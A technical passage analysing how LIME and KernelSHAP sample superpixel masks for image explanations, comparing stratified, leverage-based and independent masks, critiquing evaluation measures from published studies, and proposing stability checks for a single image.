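An image with 50 superpixels has far too many masks for KernelSHAP to try them all, so KernelSHAP samples masks in proportion to their regression weights, then gives the sampled masks equal weight in the regression. The probability that a sampled mask keeps m of the k superpixels is therefore proportional to 1/(m(k − m)), which is highest when the mask keeps nearly all or nearly none of them.

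Musco and Witter call this choice heuristic. A mask with a large weight in the regression may still be uninformative if many other masks carry the same information. They instead use leverage scores, which measure how far a row of a regression table can pull the fit towards its own response. The leverage score of a row a of a table A is a(AᵀA)⁻¹aᵀ, with a generalised inverse if AᵀA has no inverse.

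For the Shapley regression, this score has a simple form. KernelSHAP's constraint fixes the sum of the coefficients, so only the deviation of each mask from its own average entry, m/k, matters. Musco and Witter show that the leverage score is the regression weight multiplied by m(k − m):

[1 / (C(k, m) · m · (k − m))] · m(k − m) = 1/C(k, m).

For every m from 1 to k − 1, the leverage scores of the C(k, m) masks with m visible superpixels add up to 1. Sampling masks in proportion to leverage therefore makes each of these counts equally likely. Leverage SHAP does this by drawing a count uniformly and then a random mask with that count. This is the stratified distribution of Rashid and colleagues without the all-hidden and all-visible masks, which Leverage SHAP evaluates only once each.

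| Retained count, out of 50 | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Independent masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 11.2% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.0009% |
| 45 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.0000002% |
| 49 | 11.4% | 2.0% | 4 × 10⁻¹²% |

Leverage SHAP also weights its masks after drawing them, because its sampling proportions differ from the regression's weights. The correction is proportional to 1/(m(k − m)) for a mask that retains m of k superpixels, and it varies only about 13-fold for 50 superpixels, whereas LIME's correction weights vary by a factor of more than 100 trillion. Sampling each retained count equally often therefore suits the Shapley value, since the masks need little correction afterwards.

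For the Banzhaf value, if the regression weights all 2ᵏ masks equally and includes an intercept, every mask has the same leverage score, (k + 1)/2ᵏ. Sampling in proportion to leverage then means keeping each superpixel independently with probability 1/2, as the LIME library does. Stratified masks with correction weights use the distribution that suits the Shapley value, even though the coefficients they estimate are close to the Banzhaf value.

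#### Pairs of opposite masks

KernelSHAP implementations often score each mask together with its complement, which swaps the hidden and visible superpixels. Each superpixel is then visible in exactly half of the masks. Musco and Witter credit Covert and Lee (2021) with showing that this pairing substantially improves KernelSHAP. In Musco and Witter's own tests of Leverage SHAP, pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

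Pairing works because it removes some interactions from the estimates. If a visible superpixel is written as +1 and a hidden one as −1, the product of two entries is the same for a mask and its complement, so it changes both scores equally. If both masks also have the same weight, the interaction affects only the intercept. For the bird that the network recognises from its head or its body, paired fair-coin masks give exactly 0.45 for both parts once there are enough masks to separate the superpixels, while unpaired masks only approach this value. Products of three entries change sign between a mask and its complement, and remain a source of error.

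The SHAP library also avoids drawing the same mask repeatedly. If enough masks are allotted to a given number of retained superpixels, it scores every mask that retains that number. With 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks, it can score all 100 masks that hide or keep one superpixel, but not all 2,450 that hide or keep two. Musco and Witter found that sampling without replacement helped when the number of sampled masks approached the number of possible masks, but made little difference when there were many features, as is usual for images.

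#### Guarantees and measured errors

Musco and Witter prove that Leverage SHAP needs a number of masks of the order of

k log(k/δ) + k/(εδ)

to bring the regression's squared error within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, with probability 1 − δ. Apart from the logarithm, the number of masks grows in proportion to the number of superpixels. The resulting error in the Shapley values also depends on how badly the best additive surrogate fits the score, so a classifier with strong interactions needs more masks. When they submitted the paper, they knew of no comparable guarantee for KernelSHAP. They report that Chen and colleagues later provided one in a 2025 framework that covers both methods.

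They compared the methods on eight tabular data sets from the SHAP library. The models were ensembles of decision trees, for which a separate algorithm computes the exact Shapley values. The table covers three of the data sets and gives the mean squared error relative to the squared length of the true values, with ten model evaluations per feature.

| Data set | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
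|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Leverage SHAP had the lowest error on every data set except the smallest, where both improved methods could score every possible mask and were nearly exact. Most of the gain over plain KernelSHAP comes from pairing and sampling without replacement, which the library's version also uses. Equal retained counts have a smaller effect, about 30% on NHANES and 40% on Communities. The experiments included no images, and tree ensembles of limited depth may have weaker interactions among many features than an image classifier has among superpixels.

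Unlike the published algorithm, the released code fixes the number of masks for each retained count in advance, which is strict stratified sampling. Musco and Witter used this version in their main experiments, although their proof doesn't strictly cover it. They also report that Covert and Lee's provably unbiased variant of KernelSHAP performs worse than the original. Removing a small bias can add enough variance to increase the total error, and this also applies to the correction weights for LIME.

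Leverage scores depend only on the masks and their weights, so they don't reflect where a particular classifier's score changes. Masks drawn by fair coin flips have ideal leverage for estimating the Banzhaf value, but only about one in a thousand shows the whole ten-superpixel object.

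## What the ImageNet comparison shows

Rashid and colleagues tested both kinds of masks on ResNet50 with photographs from ImageNet. They looked closely at one photograph of a hyena, then compared three summary measures on 150 images. The stratified masks did better on all three, but each measure can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

### The hyena

ResNet50 classifies the photograph as "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%. Rashid and colleagues divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels by setting quickshift's maximum distance to 8.691, 4.956, 4.092 and 3.632 respectively. Each explanation used 1,000 masks and the default mean-colour fill. They ran every setting ten times and averaged the results.

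With independent masks and 50 superpixels, the scores varied enough for the heatmap to highlight some regions. As the number of superpixels grew, the scores bunched together, and the coefficients became smaller and more alike. With stratified masks, the scores were spread out in all four segmentations. Some superpixels had large coefficients and others had coefficients near zero, and the heatmaps highlighted roughly the same part of the photograph each time.

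The scores of the stratified masks are distributed very differently in different strata. Rashid and colleagues take this as further evidence that stratified masks are necessary, but their argument requires the coefficients to differ between strata. The scores can differ even when the coefficients are the same, as happens with the classifier that needs any 70 of 100 superpixels.

### The 150 images

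The larger comparison used the first 150 images of the ImageNet Object Localization dataset. A search over quickshift's maximum distance produced segmentations of each image with the same four numbers of superpixels. LIME again ran ten times with each kind of mask on each segmentation, for a total of 12,000 explanations and 12 million masked images.

The plots of the coefficient of variation against range coverage have one dot per image. Stratified masks covered the range of scores well, while independent masks left some images with low coverage. Those were also the images whose coefficients varied least. In a third set of plots, R² was higher on average with stratified masks.

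Rashid and colleagues state on their conference poster that about one image in five in the dataset suffers from severe undersampling with independent masks. One in five of the first 150 images is 30. Even if those 150 were a random sample, the share in the whole dataset could plausibly lie between 14% and 27%. The share would also change with the network, the fill and the number of superpixels, since black fill alone spread out the scores of the indigo bunting.

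Rashid and colleagues show heatmaps for seven of the images, with 50 and with 200 superpixels. They chose five of the seven from the low-variation group, because the scores for these images vary little with independent masks. With 200 superpixels and independent masks, nearly all the scores for these five are close to zero and the heatmaps are almost uniform, while the stratified heatmaps still highlight a region. In the other two images, the scores vary with independent masks, and the two methods give similar explanations. Because the five were selected for low variation, they illustrate the failure but can't show how often stratified masks fix it.

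### Range coverage

Range coverage counts every response equally, whatever its weight in the regression. With 200 superpixels, 1,000 stratified masks include about ten that hide at most one superpixel and about ten that keep at most one. The 99th percentile of the scores is therefore usually close to or above the original image's score, and the 1st percentile is close to or below the score of the fully hidden image. As a result, range coverage is near 1 for almost any image whose score falls to zero when everything is hidden.

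The improvement therefore comes from how the masks are drawn, and the correction weights then remove nearly all the influence of the masks that produced it. A fairer comparison would use weighted percentiles, counting each response in proportion to its correction weight. With enough masks, the weighted range coverage would be the same as with independent masks.

### The coefficient of variation

Rashid and colleagues measure how clearly an explanation singles out some superpixels with the coefficient of variation:

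CV(β) = σ/μ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the k coefficients and μ is their mean. If all the coefficients are equal, it is 0. For the coefficients 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.17 and the coefficient of variation is 1.1. The plots highlight explanations with an average below 1.

Random error also makes the coefficients differ from one another, so it raises this measure too. Corrected stratified masks produce more random error than independent ones. With 200 superpixels, their standard errors are about five times as large, assuming the responses scatter equally around the surrogate at every retained count and there is no ridge penalty. The effective sample size implies a factor of 2.8, which is too low because that rule only works when the masks far outnumber the coefficients.

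Suppose that each of 200 superpixels has a true coefficient of 0.005 and that the responses scatter around the surrogate with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 1,000 independent masks, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of 0.0014, and the coefficient of variation is about 0.3. With corrected stratified masks, the standard error is about 0.007 and the coefficient of variation about 1.5. The explanation from stratified masks would exceed the threshold of 1, although all superpixels affect the classifier equally. Averaging the coefficients of variation from ten runs doesn't help, because random error raises each one. Averaging the superpixel coefficients across runs before computing the coefficient of variation would remove much of the error.

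The measure is also unstable when positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel. If one of 50 superpixels has a coefficient of 0.30, another has −0.29 and the rest have zero, the mean is 0.0002 and the coefficient of variation is about 295. Changing −0.29 to −0.30 makes the coefficient of variation undefined, and changing it to −0.31 makes the coefficient of variation about −300, although the three heatmaps would look the same.

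The coefficient of variation is also hard to compare between segmentations because it depends on the number of superpixels, k. If only one superpixel has a nonzero coefficient, the value is √(k − 1), which is 7 for 50 superpixels and about 14 for 200. The formula also doesn't include the superpixels' positions, so a heatmap that highlights the background can score as high as one that highlights the hyena. A low value can indicate a nearly uniform explanation, but a high value is not evidence that the highlighted region is the right one.

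### R² on the masks used for fitting

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studies networks that predict how authentic people find an image. It treats a LIME explanation as meaningful only if the surrogate's predictions are close to the model's. The value of R², which seems to measure this closeness directly, depends on which masks LIME uses to calculate it.

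With 200 superpixels, even pure noise gives an average R² of about 0.2 for independent masks and more than 0.9 for corrected stratified masks. We should therefore expect a higher R² from stratified masks even if their explanations are no better.

Testing the surrogates on new masks would reveal the difference. R² is negative when a surrogate predicts the responses less accurately than their average does. For pure noise, a surrogate fitted to 1,000 independent masks would have an R² of about −0.25 on new independent masks, and one fitted to corrected stratified masks would have an R² of about −7.

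The two R² values are also computed from different sets of responses. Without the correction, stratified masks can produce a high R² just from the number of superpixels retained. For the classifier that needs any 70 of 100 superpixels, a surrogate that gives every superpixel the same coefficient, and so ranks no region above another, has an R² of about 0.64 because the score tends to be higher when more of the image is visible.

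### Why the heatmaps look sharper

The stratified heatmaps of the hyena are clearer than the independent ones and highlight the same spot in four segmentations. This is unexpected because the correction weights give stratified masks the same target coefficients as independent masks, but with fewer effective masks, so the stratified heatmaps should look like the independent ones with more random error.

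The coefficients are also much larger. Verda, a co-author of the 2024 paper, reprints both sets of heatmaps in his textbook *Notes on Explainability and Optimization* (2026). The table gives the labels on the colour scales, matched to the heatmaps by their order in the figure. The last column gives the increase expected from random error alone, assuming equal scatter and no penalty.

| Superpixels | Scale, independent | Scale, stratified | Increase | Expected from random error |
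|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.1 | ±0.25 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | ±0.02 | ±0.1 | 5 times | 3 times |
| 150 | ±0.02 | ±0.1 | 5 times | 4 times |
| 200 | ±0.01 | ±0.1 | 10 times | 5 times |

The ratios are rough because the labels are rounded and may not mark the exact ends of the scales. But the values in both columns rise with the number of superpixels, and random error could account for much of the increase at 150 or 200 superpixels. The scatter may also be larger among masks that keep more of the image, where the score begins to rise, which would increase the error further.

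Random error is unlikely to explain the difference at 50 superpixels. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, and even at that maximum, the average of ten corrected runs would have a standard error of about 0.02 per coefficient. If the labels are close to the ends of the scales, an error of this size is too small to raise the largest coefficient from 0.1 to 0.25.

Random error is also unlikely to favour the same part of the photograph in four segmentations, each with its own masks. This consistency is the best evidence that the stratified heatmaps contain real information about the classifier. But it comes from a visual comparison of one image, and Rashid and colleagues don't report how much the highlighted areas overlap.

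#### Too few masks for the weights to work

Real information could come from the small number of masks. If a surrogate has as many coefficients as there are masks, it can fit every response exactly, and the weights don't affect the fit. The corrected regression with 200 superpixels is close to this case. A mask that keeps 120 superpixels has more than half the influence on the fit of one that keeps 100, although its correction weight is only about 2% as large.

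The regression therefore uses images that are 60% visible more than one would expect from the published weights. If ResNet50 begins to recognise the hyena in those images, the coefficients will reflect it. By contrast, about 95% of independent masks keep only 86 to 114 superpixels. The heatmap would then be sharper because of what ResNet50 recognises, but this advantage would disappear with more masks, as the coefficients approached the common target. With 50 superpixels there are about five effective masks per coefficient, so this effect should be small.

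#### The penalty and the code

The ridge penalty works in the opposite direction. It shrinks the coefficients from independent masks by less than 1%, but with 200 superpixels it would shrink those from corrected stratified masks by roughly 10%. It would also reduce the random error of the stratified coefficients from about five times that of independent masks to between three and four times. Rashid and colleagues expect their results to extend to ridge regression.

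Another possibility is that the correction was weaker in the experiments than in the formula. On the package's page, Rashid and colleagues state that the code follows the published algorithm. But the original library takes a square root when it calculates the distance weight, so it matters whether the code multiplies by the correction before or after taking the root. With 50 superpixels, a mask that keeps 35 should have 1/56 of the correction weight of a mask that keeps 25, but it would have about 1/7.5 if the code multiplied before taking the root.

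If the program omitted the correction altogether, the target would change. The coefficients of an object that needs ten visible superpixels would rise from 0.002 to 0.045, so sharper heatmaps would be expected. A weak or missing correction would fit the larger scale at 50 superpixels better than the other explanations do, but rounded colour labels are weak evidence of a fault in the program.

### Tests that would decide

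The quickest test is to explain the hyena image with 50 superpixels and about 20,000 stratified masks, then fit the surrogate to the same responses with and without the correction. If the responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, that many masks brings the standard error of a corrected coefficient below 0.01, so the corrected heatmap must agree with one from independent masks. If it does, the earlier difference came from the small number of masks. If it is still much stronger, the program isn't applying the published correction. The uncorrected fit needs no more classifier calls and would show how much of the sharpness comes from giving every stratum equal weight.

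The existing runs could also show whether the explanations are stable. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving Trust in Safety-Critical AI Systems*, Rashid (2026) says the method reduces variance and makes explanations more consistent. The 2024 comparison doesn't report agreement between its ten runs. Lindl and colleagues measured such agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the runs rank the superpixels in unrelated orders and 1 if the order is always the same. Calculating W for both kinds of masks, with the segmentation held fixed, would test Rashid's claim.

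Stability across segmentations needs a separate comparison. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) made a similar one in the supplement to the paper that introduced LIME-G, where they measured how sensitive heatmaps are to a method's settings. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical. It was 0.573 for LIME (50) and 0.155 for LIME (150). The 50 and 150 are probably numbers of superpixels. If so, the result supports the finding that heatmaps from independent masks become less reliable in finer segmentations. The correlation fell less for LIME-G, from 0.667 to 0.379, so the fill also contributes to the problem.

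Neither kind of agreement shows that an explanation is correct. One could start to test correctness by comparing the surrogates' predictions with the classifier's scores on held-out masks, which neither regression used. The comparison should use the same masks for both surrogates and report results separately for each range of retained counts. A surrogate fitted to stratified masks might predict scores better for nearly complete images and worse for half-hidden ones, and a single R² would not show this difference.

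Deletion and insertion curves test the ranking of the superpixels. A deletion curve shows the score as the superpixels are hidden one by one, starting with the largest coefficient. A good ranking makes the score fall early. An insertion curve starts with the fully hidden image and shows the score as the superpixels are revealed in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise early. Both curves depend on the fill, and each should be compared with a curve for a random order.

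The clearest test uses a classifier whose behaviour is known in advance, such as a program that returns a high score only when ten chosen superpixels are visible. One can then count how many of those superpixels have coefficients in the top ten under each method. Comparing explanations with the outlines of objects in photographs is a weaker test, because ResNet50 may recognise a hyena partly from its surroundings.

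Little outside evidence exists so far. The University of Turin's record of the paper by Rashid and colleagues lists five Scopus citations, and Verda refers readers to the 2024 experiments for evidence that the method works. Repeating the experiments should be fairly easy, since Rashid and colleagues have published their example code and full results, and the most informative test can be run on a single photograph.

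## Choosing masks, superpixels and sample sizes for images

A LIME user has to settle the superpixels before the masks, and the number of superpixels largely determines how many masks the regression needs.

### What a finer segmentation costs

Small superpixels follow the outline of an object more closely than large ones. A large superpixel may cover half a bird and a piece of the branch behind it, and no number of masks can then separate their effects. But each additional superpixel adds a coefficient to estimate, and with more superpixels, the share of the image that independent masks keep tends to stay closer to one half.

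The coefficients also shrink when superpixels are divided. Suppose a region adds 0.20 to the score, and using 200 superpixels instead of 50 divides it into four parts that add 0.05 each. If the responses scatter around the surrogate with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with 1,000 independent masks is about 0.013 for 50 superpixels and 0.014 for 200. The whole region's coefficient is therefore 15 times its standard error, but each part's is only 3.5 times. Restoring the original ratio takes about 15,400 masks. In general, dividing every superpixel into m parts requires roughly m² times as many masks. It requires more if the region adds to the score only when all its parts are visible, because the coefficients then shrink faster than 1/m.

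### Segmenting scanned documents

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how segmentation affects LIME explanations of scanned pages. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories it often confuses. They used independent masks, black fill and no ridge penalty, with 100 to 8,000 masks per explanation. Their formula for the distance weights differs from the LIME library's, but as printed it gives typical masks similar weights, so the effective sample size is about 88% of the number of masks.

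They compared two general-purpose algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with regions designed for documents. SLIC groups pixels by colour and position around a chosen number of centres. The document regions were a regular grid, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, and combinations of the two. Agreement is the average Spearman correlation between the coefficients of repeated runs. The last two columns give the area under the insertion curve (higher is better) and the area under the deletion curve (lower is better).

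| Regions | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
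| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement is highest with a 4 × 4 grid, which is not fitted to the text, and falls steadily as the grid becomes finer. By 10 × 10 cells, it is lower than with SLIC. The number of regions therefore matters as well as their fit to the layout.

These correlations also indicate how many more masks an explanation needs. Each run's coefficients are the target coefficients plus random error, so the correlation r between two runs is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between regions. Using m times as many masks divides the error variance by about m, which raises the correlation to

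m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r).

At a correlation of 0.43, random error contributes more variance than the real differences do. If the Spearman correlation is treated as a Pearson correlation, quickshift would need about 18 times as many masks, and SLIC about four times as many, to match the agreement of the text boxes.

The R² values are harder to interpret because they are calculated on the same masks used for fitting. R² rises from 0.244 to 0.285 between the 10 × 10 and 30 × 10 grids, although the runs agree less. The extra coefficients may explain the rise, since fitting 300 regions to 1,000 masks would give an R² of 0.30 on pure noise. Telnoff and colleagues don't state how many masks they used for the table's values, so the size of this effect is unknown.

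Insertion and deletion have a different problem because they depend on what the segmentation allows LIME to hide, as well as on how well LIME ranks the regions. With text boxes only, the rest of the page apparently stays visible, so even the "fully hidden" page keeps its lines and margins. Making the rest of the page one additional region lowers insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raises deletion from 0.031 to 0.359. Both changes are larger than the difference between SLIC and text boxes. Quickshift's low deletion value is not evidence of a good ranking, because its insertion value is just as low. This suggests that the network gives a low score to almost any partly blackened page.

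#### The identification codes

Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code specific to their category, and earlier studies found that networks use these codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, the code had the largest coefficient in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so a user looking at the top regions would have missed it.

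Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC's coarse superpixels, which merge the code with the surrounding background. But merging alone should not lower the coefficient much, because hiding a superpixel that contains the whole code still hides the code. Splitting the code across several superpixels would lower the coefficient, and one of their examples shows this. Random error is another likely cause, since a rank of 71 means that LIME estimated at least 71 coefficients.

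They also selected the 15 pages because the code had ranked first with text boxes, so the comparison can't show how often SLIC reveals a code that text boxes miss. Covering only the code and scoring the page again would test the shortcut directly and take one query.

### Segmentation compared with the choice of method

Segmentation also matters for photographs, although they have no equivalent of text boxes. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split several explanation methods into components and recombined them in more than 300 ways. They explained 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, for AlexNet, VGG-16 and a ResNet, using about 49 segments per image.

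Each combination was rated by hiding the image in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The rating is the average score in the first case minus the average in the second, so a good explanation gets a high value. The table gives the ratings in per cent for independent masks. RISE rates a segment by the average score of the masks that keep it visible, and SHAP here means a regression with KernelSHAP's weights.

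| Masks | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

With 400 masks or more, the methods differ by less than two percentage points. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that how importance is calculated, which most papers concentrate on, has little effect, while the segmentation has a significant one. Smoothing also helped. They faded the fill out towards the border of each segment and gave each pixel a weighted average of the importance of nearby segments, instead of one value per segment.

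Their conclusion does not hold for very small samples. With 50 masks and 49 segments, the regression has as many coefficients as responses, counting the intercept, and LIME does much worse than simple averages. With about eight masks per segment, LIME did nearly as well as it did with 4,000 or 8,000 masks. Eight per segment is a reasonable starting point for around 50 segments, but finer segmentations will need more per segment.

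Pihlgren and Främling also tested masks that start at the extremes. They hid nothing, then everything, then one segment at a time, then all but one, then pairs, until the budget ran out. With 400 masks, LIME's rating was 15.6, compared with 24.1 for independent masks. For an image with 49 segments, each of these 400 masks hides at most two segments or keeps at most two, so none of the images is half hidden. The result is evidence against sampling only the extremes, but it doesn't test stratified masks, which also cover the middle.

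### Measuring variation between runs

Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but no more accurate, so measuring the variation between runs requires new seeds with the same superpixels. It helps to report both the rank correlation over all superpixels and the overlap of the top five. The rank correlation includes the background, where the true coefficients may be almost equal and their order mostly due to chance. The overlap ignores the background but can change a great deal when the fifth and sixth coefficients are close.

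Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, add a measure of sign changes. If a superpixel's coefficient is positive in a share p of the runs, its sign entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 if the sign never changes, 1 if it is positive half the time, and 0.81 if it is positive in 15 of 20 runs. They estimate p from a smoothed distribution of the coefficients instead of a plain count. A sign change matters when an explanation presents a region as evidence against the class, but it is expected for an irrelevant patch of sky whose true coefficient is zero.

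Their combined score multiplies one minus the average sign entropy by a measure of rank agreement. With the setting they chose, 80% of the rank agreement depends on whether both runs put the same superpixel first, so a high score shows little about the order of the other superpixels.

#### What SLICE changes

SLICE changes which superpixels LIME keeps and how it fills the hidden ones. It draws 10,000 random resamples of the masks and scores, fits a ridge regression to each, and uses the fits to estimate the sign entropy of each superpixel's coefficient. It drops every superpixel whose sign is uncertain and repeats the process with the rest. It fills hidden superpixels with a Gaussian blur and chooses the strength of the blur for each image and classifier by maximising the adjusted R², a version of R² with a deduction for the number of coefficients.

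Bora and colleagues ran LIME and SLICE 20 times on 50 pet photographs and 50 from the Pascal VOC collection, with InceptionV3 and ResNet50. In their example of plain LIME, some superpixels that were among the five most positive in one run were negative in another. SLICE removed such sign changes and scored much higher than LIME on the combined measure for both data sets and both networks. Most of the gain came from the blur, since blur alone did nearly as well as the full method. Dropping uncertain superpixels while keeping the original fill helped less.

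This calls for caution because the blur is very weak. Bora and colleagues show strengths from 0.1 to 1 pixel. At 0.1 the image is practically unchanged, and at 1 it loses only fine detail. Small changes to an image tend to change the score almost linearly, so choosing the blur by its R² may favour the weakest blurs. The coefficients then describe sensitivity to a slight loss of detail rather than the effect of removing a region.

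In deletion and insertion tests, SLICE was better than LIME on most images, but the median improvement in the area under the curve was only 0.002 to 0.01. One of the tests used blur to hide regions, which favours the method fitted with blur. SLICE took about four to five times as long as LIME, at 89 seconds per image instead of 19 for InceptionV3. LIME could use roughly four times as many masks in that time, which by the formula above would raise an agreement from 0.43 to 0.75. Bora and colleagues did not compare the two at equal running time.

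#### Stable coefficients for the wrong question

Repeated runs of LIME can agree with one another and still explain something other than what the user wanted to know. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, showed this with artificial tabular data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six groups, and in each group a different set of three features determined the class. They trained a random forest on the data, explained one case from each group 100 times, and counted how often LIME selected each feature.

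For several of the groups, LIME mostly selected the features that the tree used to divide the data, instead of the three that determined the class within the group. When Zhang and colleagues drew the samples ten times closer to one of these cases, LIME found its three local features. Drawing more samples at the original distance would only have made LIME's first selection of features more stable.

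With a thousand independent masks, LIME may reliably identify the regions that matter when half the image is hidden, but other regions may matter when most of it is visible. Agreement between runs shows how much random error is left in the coefficients, but not whether the masks, the fill for hidden regions or the superpixels suit the user's question.

### Spending the query budget differently

When masks are drawn independently, LIME makes the same number of classifier calls even if some masks give information similar to earlier ones. Two recent methods choose their masks more deliberately.

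#### Choosing informative masks

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, propose a method called EAGLE. It starts with ten random masks, then repeatedly draws 1,000 candidates, scores the ten most informative with the classifier, and refits the surrogate, until it has used 500 calls. The value of a candidate mask z is

w(z) · zᵀVz, with V = (XᵀWX + I)⁻¹,

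where w(z) is the distance weight and X and W contain the masks chosen so far and their weights. The product zᵀVz is large when a mask combines superpixels in a way that the earlier masks have hardly covered. It is closely related to the leverage score.

This formula doesn't include the classifier's scores, so EAGLE adapts to the masks it has already used but not to the classifier's behaviour. It could select all its masks before the first call to the classifier. It can also select only from the candidates it draws. If these come from fair coin tosses, a full run with 50 superpixels draws about 49,000 candidates, and on average fewer than one of them keeps 40 or more superpixels, so EAGLE would do little about flat responses.

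Chugh and colleagues tested it on 50 ImageNet images with VGG-16, 50 superpixels and 500 masks, and on 50 handwritten digits from MNIST. They used the Jaccard index to measure how much the top five superpixels overlapped between runs.

| Method | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.704 | 0.733 |
| BayesLIME | 0.755 | 0.765 |
| EAGLE | 0.825 | 0.861 |
| GLIME | 0.920 | 0.519 |

On ImageNet, two LIME runs share about 4.1 of their top five superpixels, and two EAGLE runs share about 4.5. BayesLIME is the fairest comparison for testing EAGLE's rule for selecting masks, because it uses the same Bayesian regression but selects masks by the uncertainty of the predicted score, ignoring distance. By this comparison, a little over half of EAGLE's advantage over LIME comes from its selection rule. Of the four methods, GLIME, which draws masks close to the original image, had the highest agreement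 between runs on ImageNet and the lowest on the digits.

EAGLE also reached BayesLIME's consistency on ImageNet with 200 calls instead of 500. Chugh and colleagues give no such figure for LIME, and they did not test whether the highlighted regions affect the score. Their theoretical guarantee, that the number of masks grows in proportion to the number of superpixels, assumes that the score is linear apart from random noise. For such a score, every mask distribution has the same target coefficients.

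#### Refining regions during the explanation

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, address the segmentation instead. LIME can't correct a poor segmentation once the masks are drawn, so ShapBPT uses a hierarchy of regions. To build it, ShapBPT starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions, preferring pairs that are similar in colour, small and compact, until one region covers the image. These merges form a binary partition tree, in which each merged region divides into the two it came from.

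ShapBPT computes the explanation from the top of the tree down. Suppose the original image scores 0.95 and the fully hidden one 0.05, and the first division separates a bird from its background. ShapBPT obtains a score with only the bird visible, say 0.90, and another with only the background visible, say 0.10. Revealing the bird adds 0.85 whether the background is hidden or visible, so the bird's contribution is 0.85. Revealing the background adds 0.05 in both cases. The two contributions add up to 0.90, the full difference in score between the original and the hidden image.

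ShapBPT then divides the region with the largest contribution and continues until the budget runs out. Each division takes two classifier calls, but regions deeper in the tree need these calls repeated with different combinations of the other branches hidden or visible. Dividing everything into 32 regions takes 682 calls, and 64 regions take 2,730. The method saves calls by leaving most of the background undivided. It may also leave a region undivided if one part raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount.

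The result approximates Shapley values. Computing it involves no regression or random masks, so it does not vary between runs, but this consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with LIME and other methods in seven experiments, including classification, object detection and detection of defects in hazelnuts. Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT did better than LIME both on curves similar to insertion and deletion and on overlap with the objects' outlines. LIME had the same number of calls as ShapBPT (100, 500 or 1,000) and used one superpixel for every five calls. With 1,000 calls, it had to estimate 200 coefficients from independent masks, the setting in which the group's 2024 paper had found nearly flat responses for the hyena. The 2026 experiments don't include stratified masks or LIME with fewer superpixels per call.

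In a separate study, 20 graduate students each ranked four kinds of heatmap for four images. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of the rankings and LIME first in 10%, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.092). Participants said they preferred ShapBPT's clear, crisp maps, a judgement more about presentation than about the classifier.

### A procedure for one image

The following checks need only LIME, but they take several times as many classifier calls as a single explanation, about 5,100 in total with five runs of 1,000 masks. It is best to use the results to choose a remedy before looking at the heatmap, because anyone who tries different fills until the heatmap highlights the bird will get the expected explanation regardless of what the classifier uses.

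1. Plot score against retained count. Score the original image, the fully hidden image and about 100 stratified masks, and mark the range k/2 ± √k, which contains about 95% of independent masks. The slope shows how much it matters how many superpixels are visible. The vertical spread at a given count shows how much it matters which ones, and only this spread can separate one superpixel from another.

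2. Calculate the range coverage of the masks that LIME will use for the fit. With stratified masks, weight the percentiles by the regression weights. If the coverage is close to zero, the heatmap has little to go on.

3. Repeat the explanation with five seeds and the same superpixels, and average the correlations between the ten pairs of runs. To get from a correlation r to a desired correlation R, multiply the number of masks by R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)). Going from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, takes nine times as many.

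4. Test each surrogate on the masks of another run, which costs no further calls. If R² is much lower there than on the masks used for fitting, the surrogate has fitted noise. With uncorrected stratified masks, compare the result with a model that knows only the retained count, since that model may already predict much of the score.

Rashid and colleagues drew the plot described in the first step for the indigo bunting image, and it immediately showed the difference between black and mean-colour fill. The table lists remedies for the results of the four checks.

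| Result of the checks | Remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores vary, but the runs disagree | More masks | Less random error, same target coefficients |
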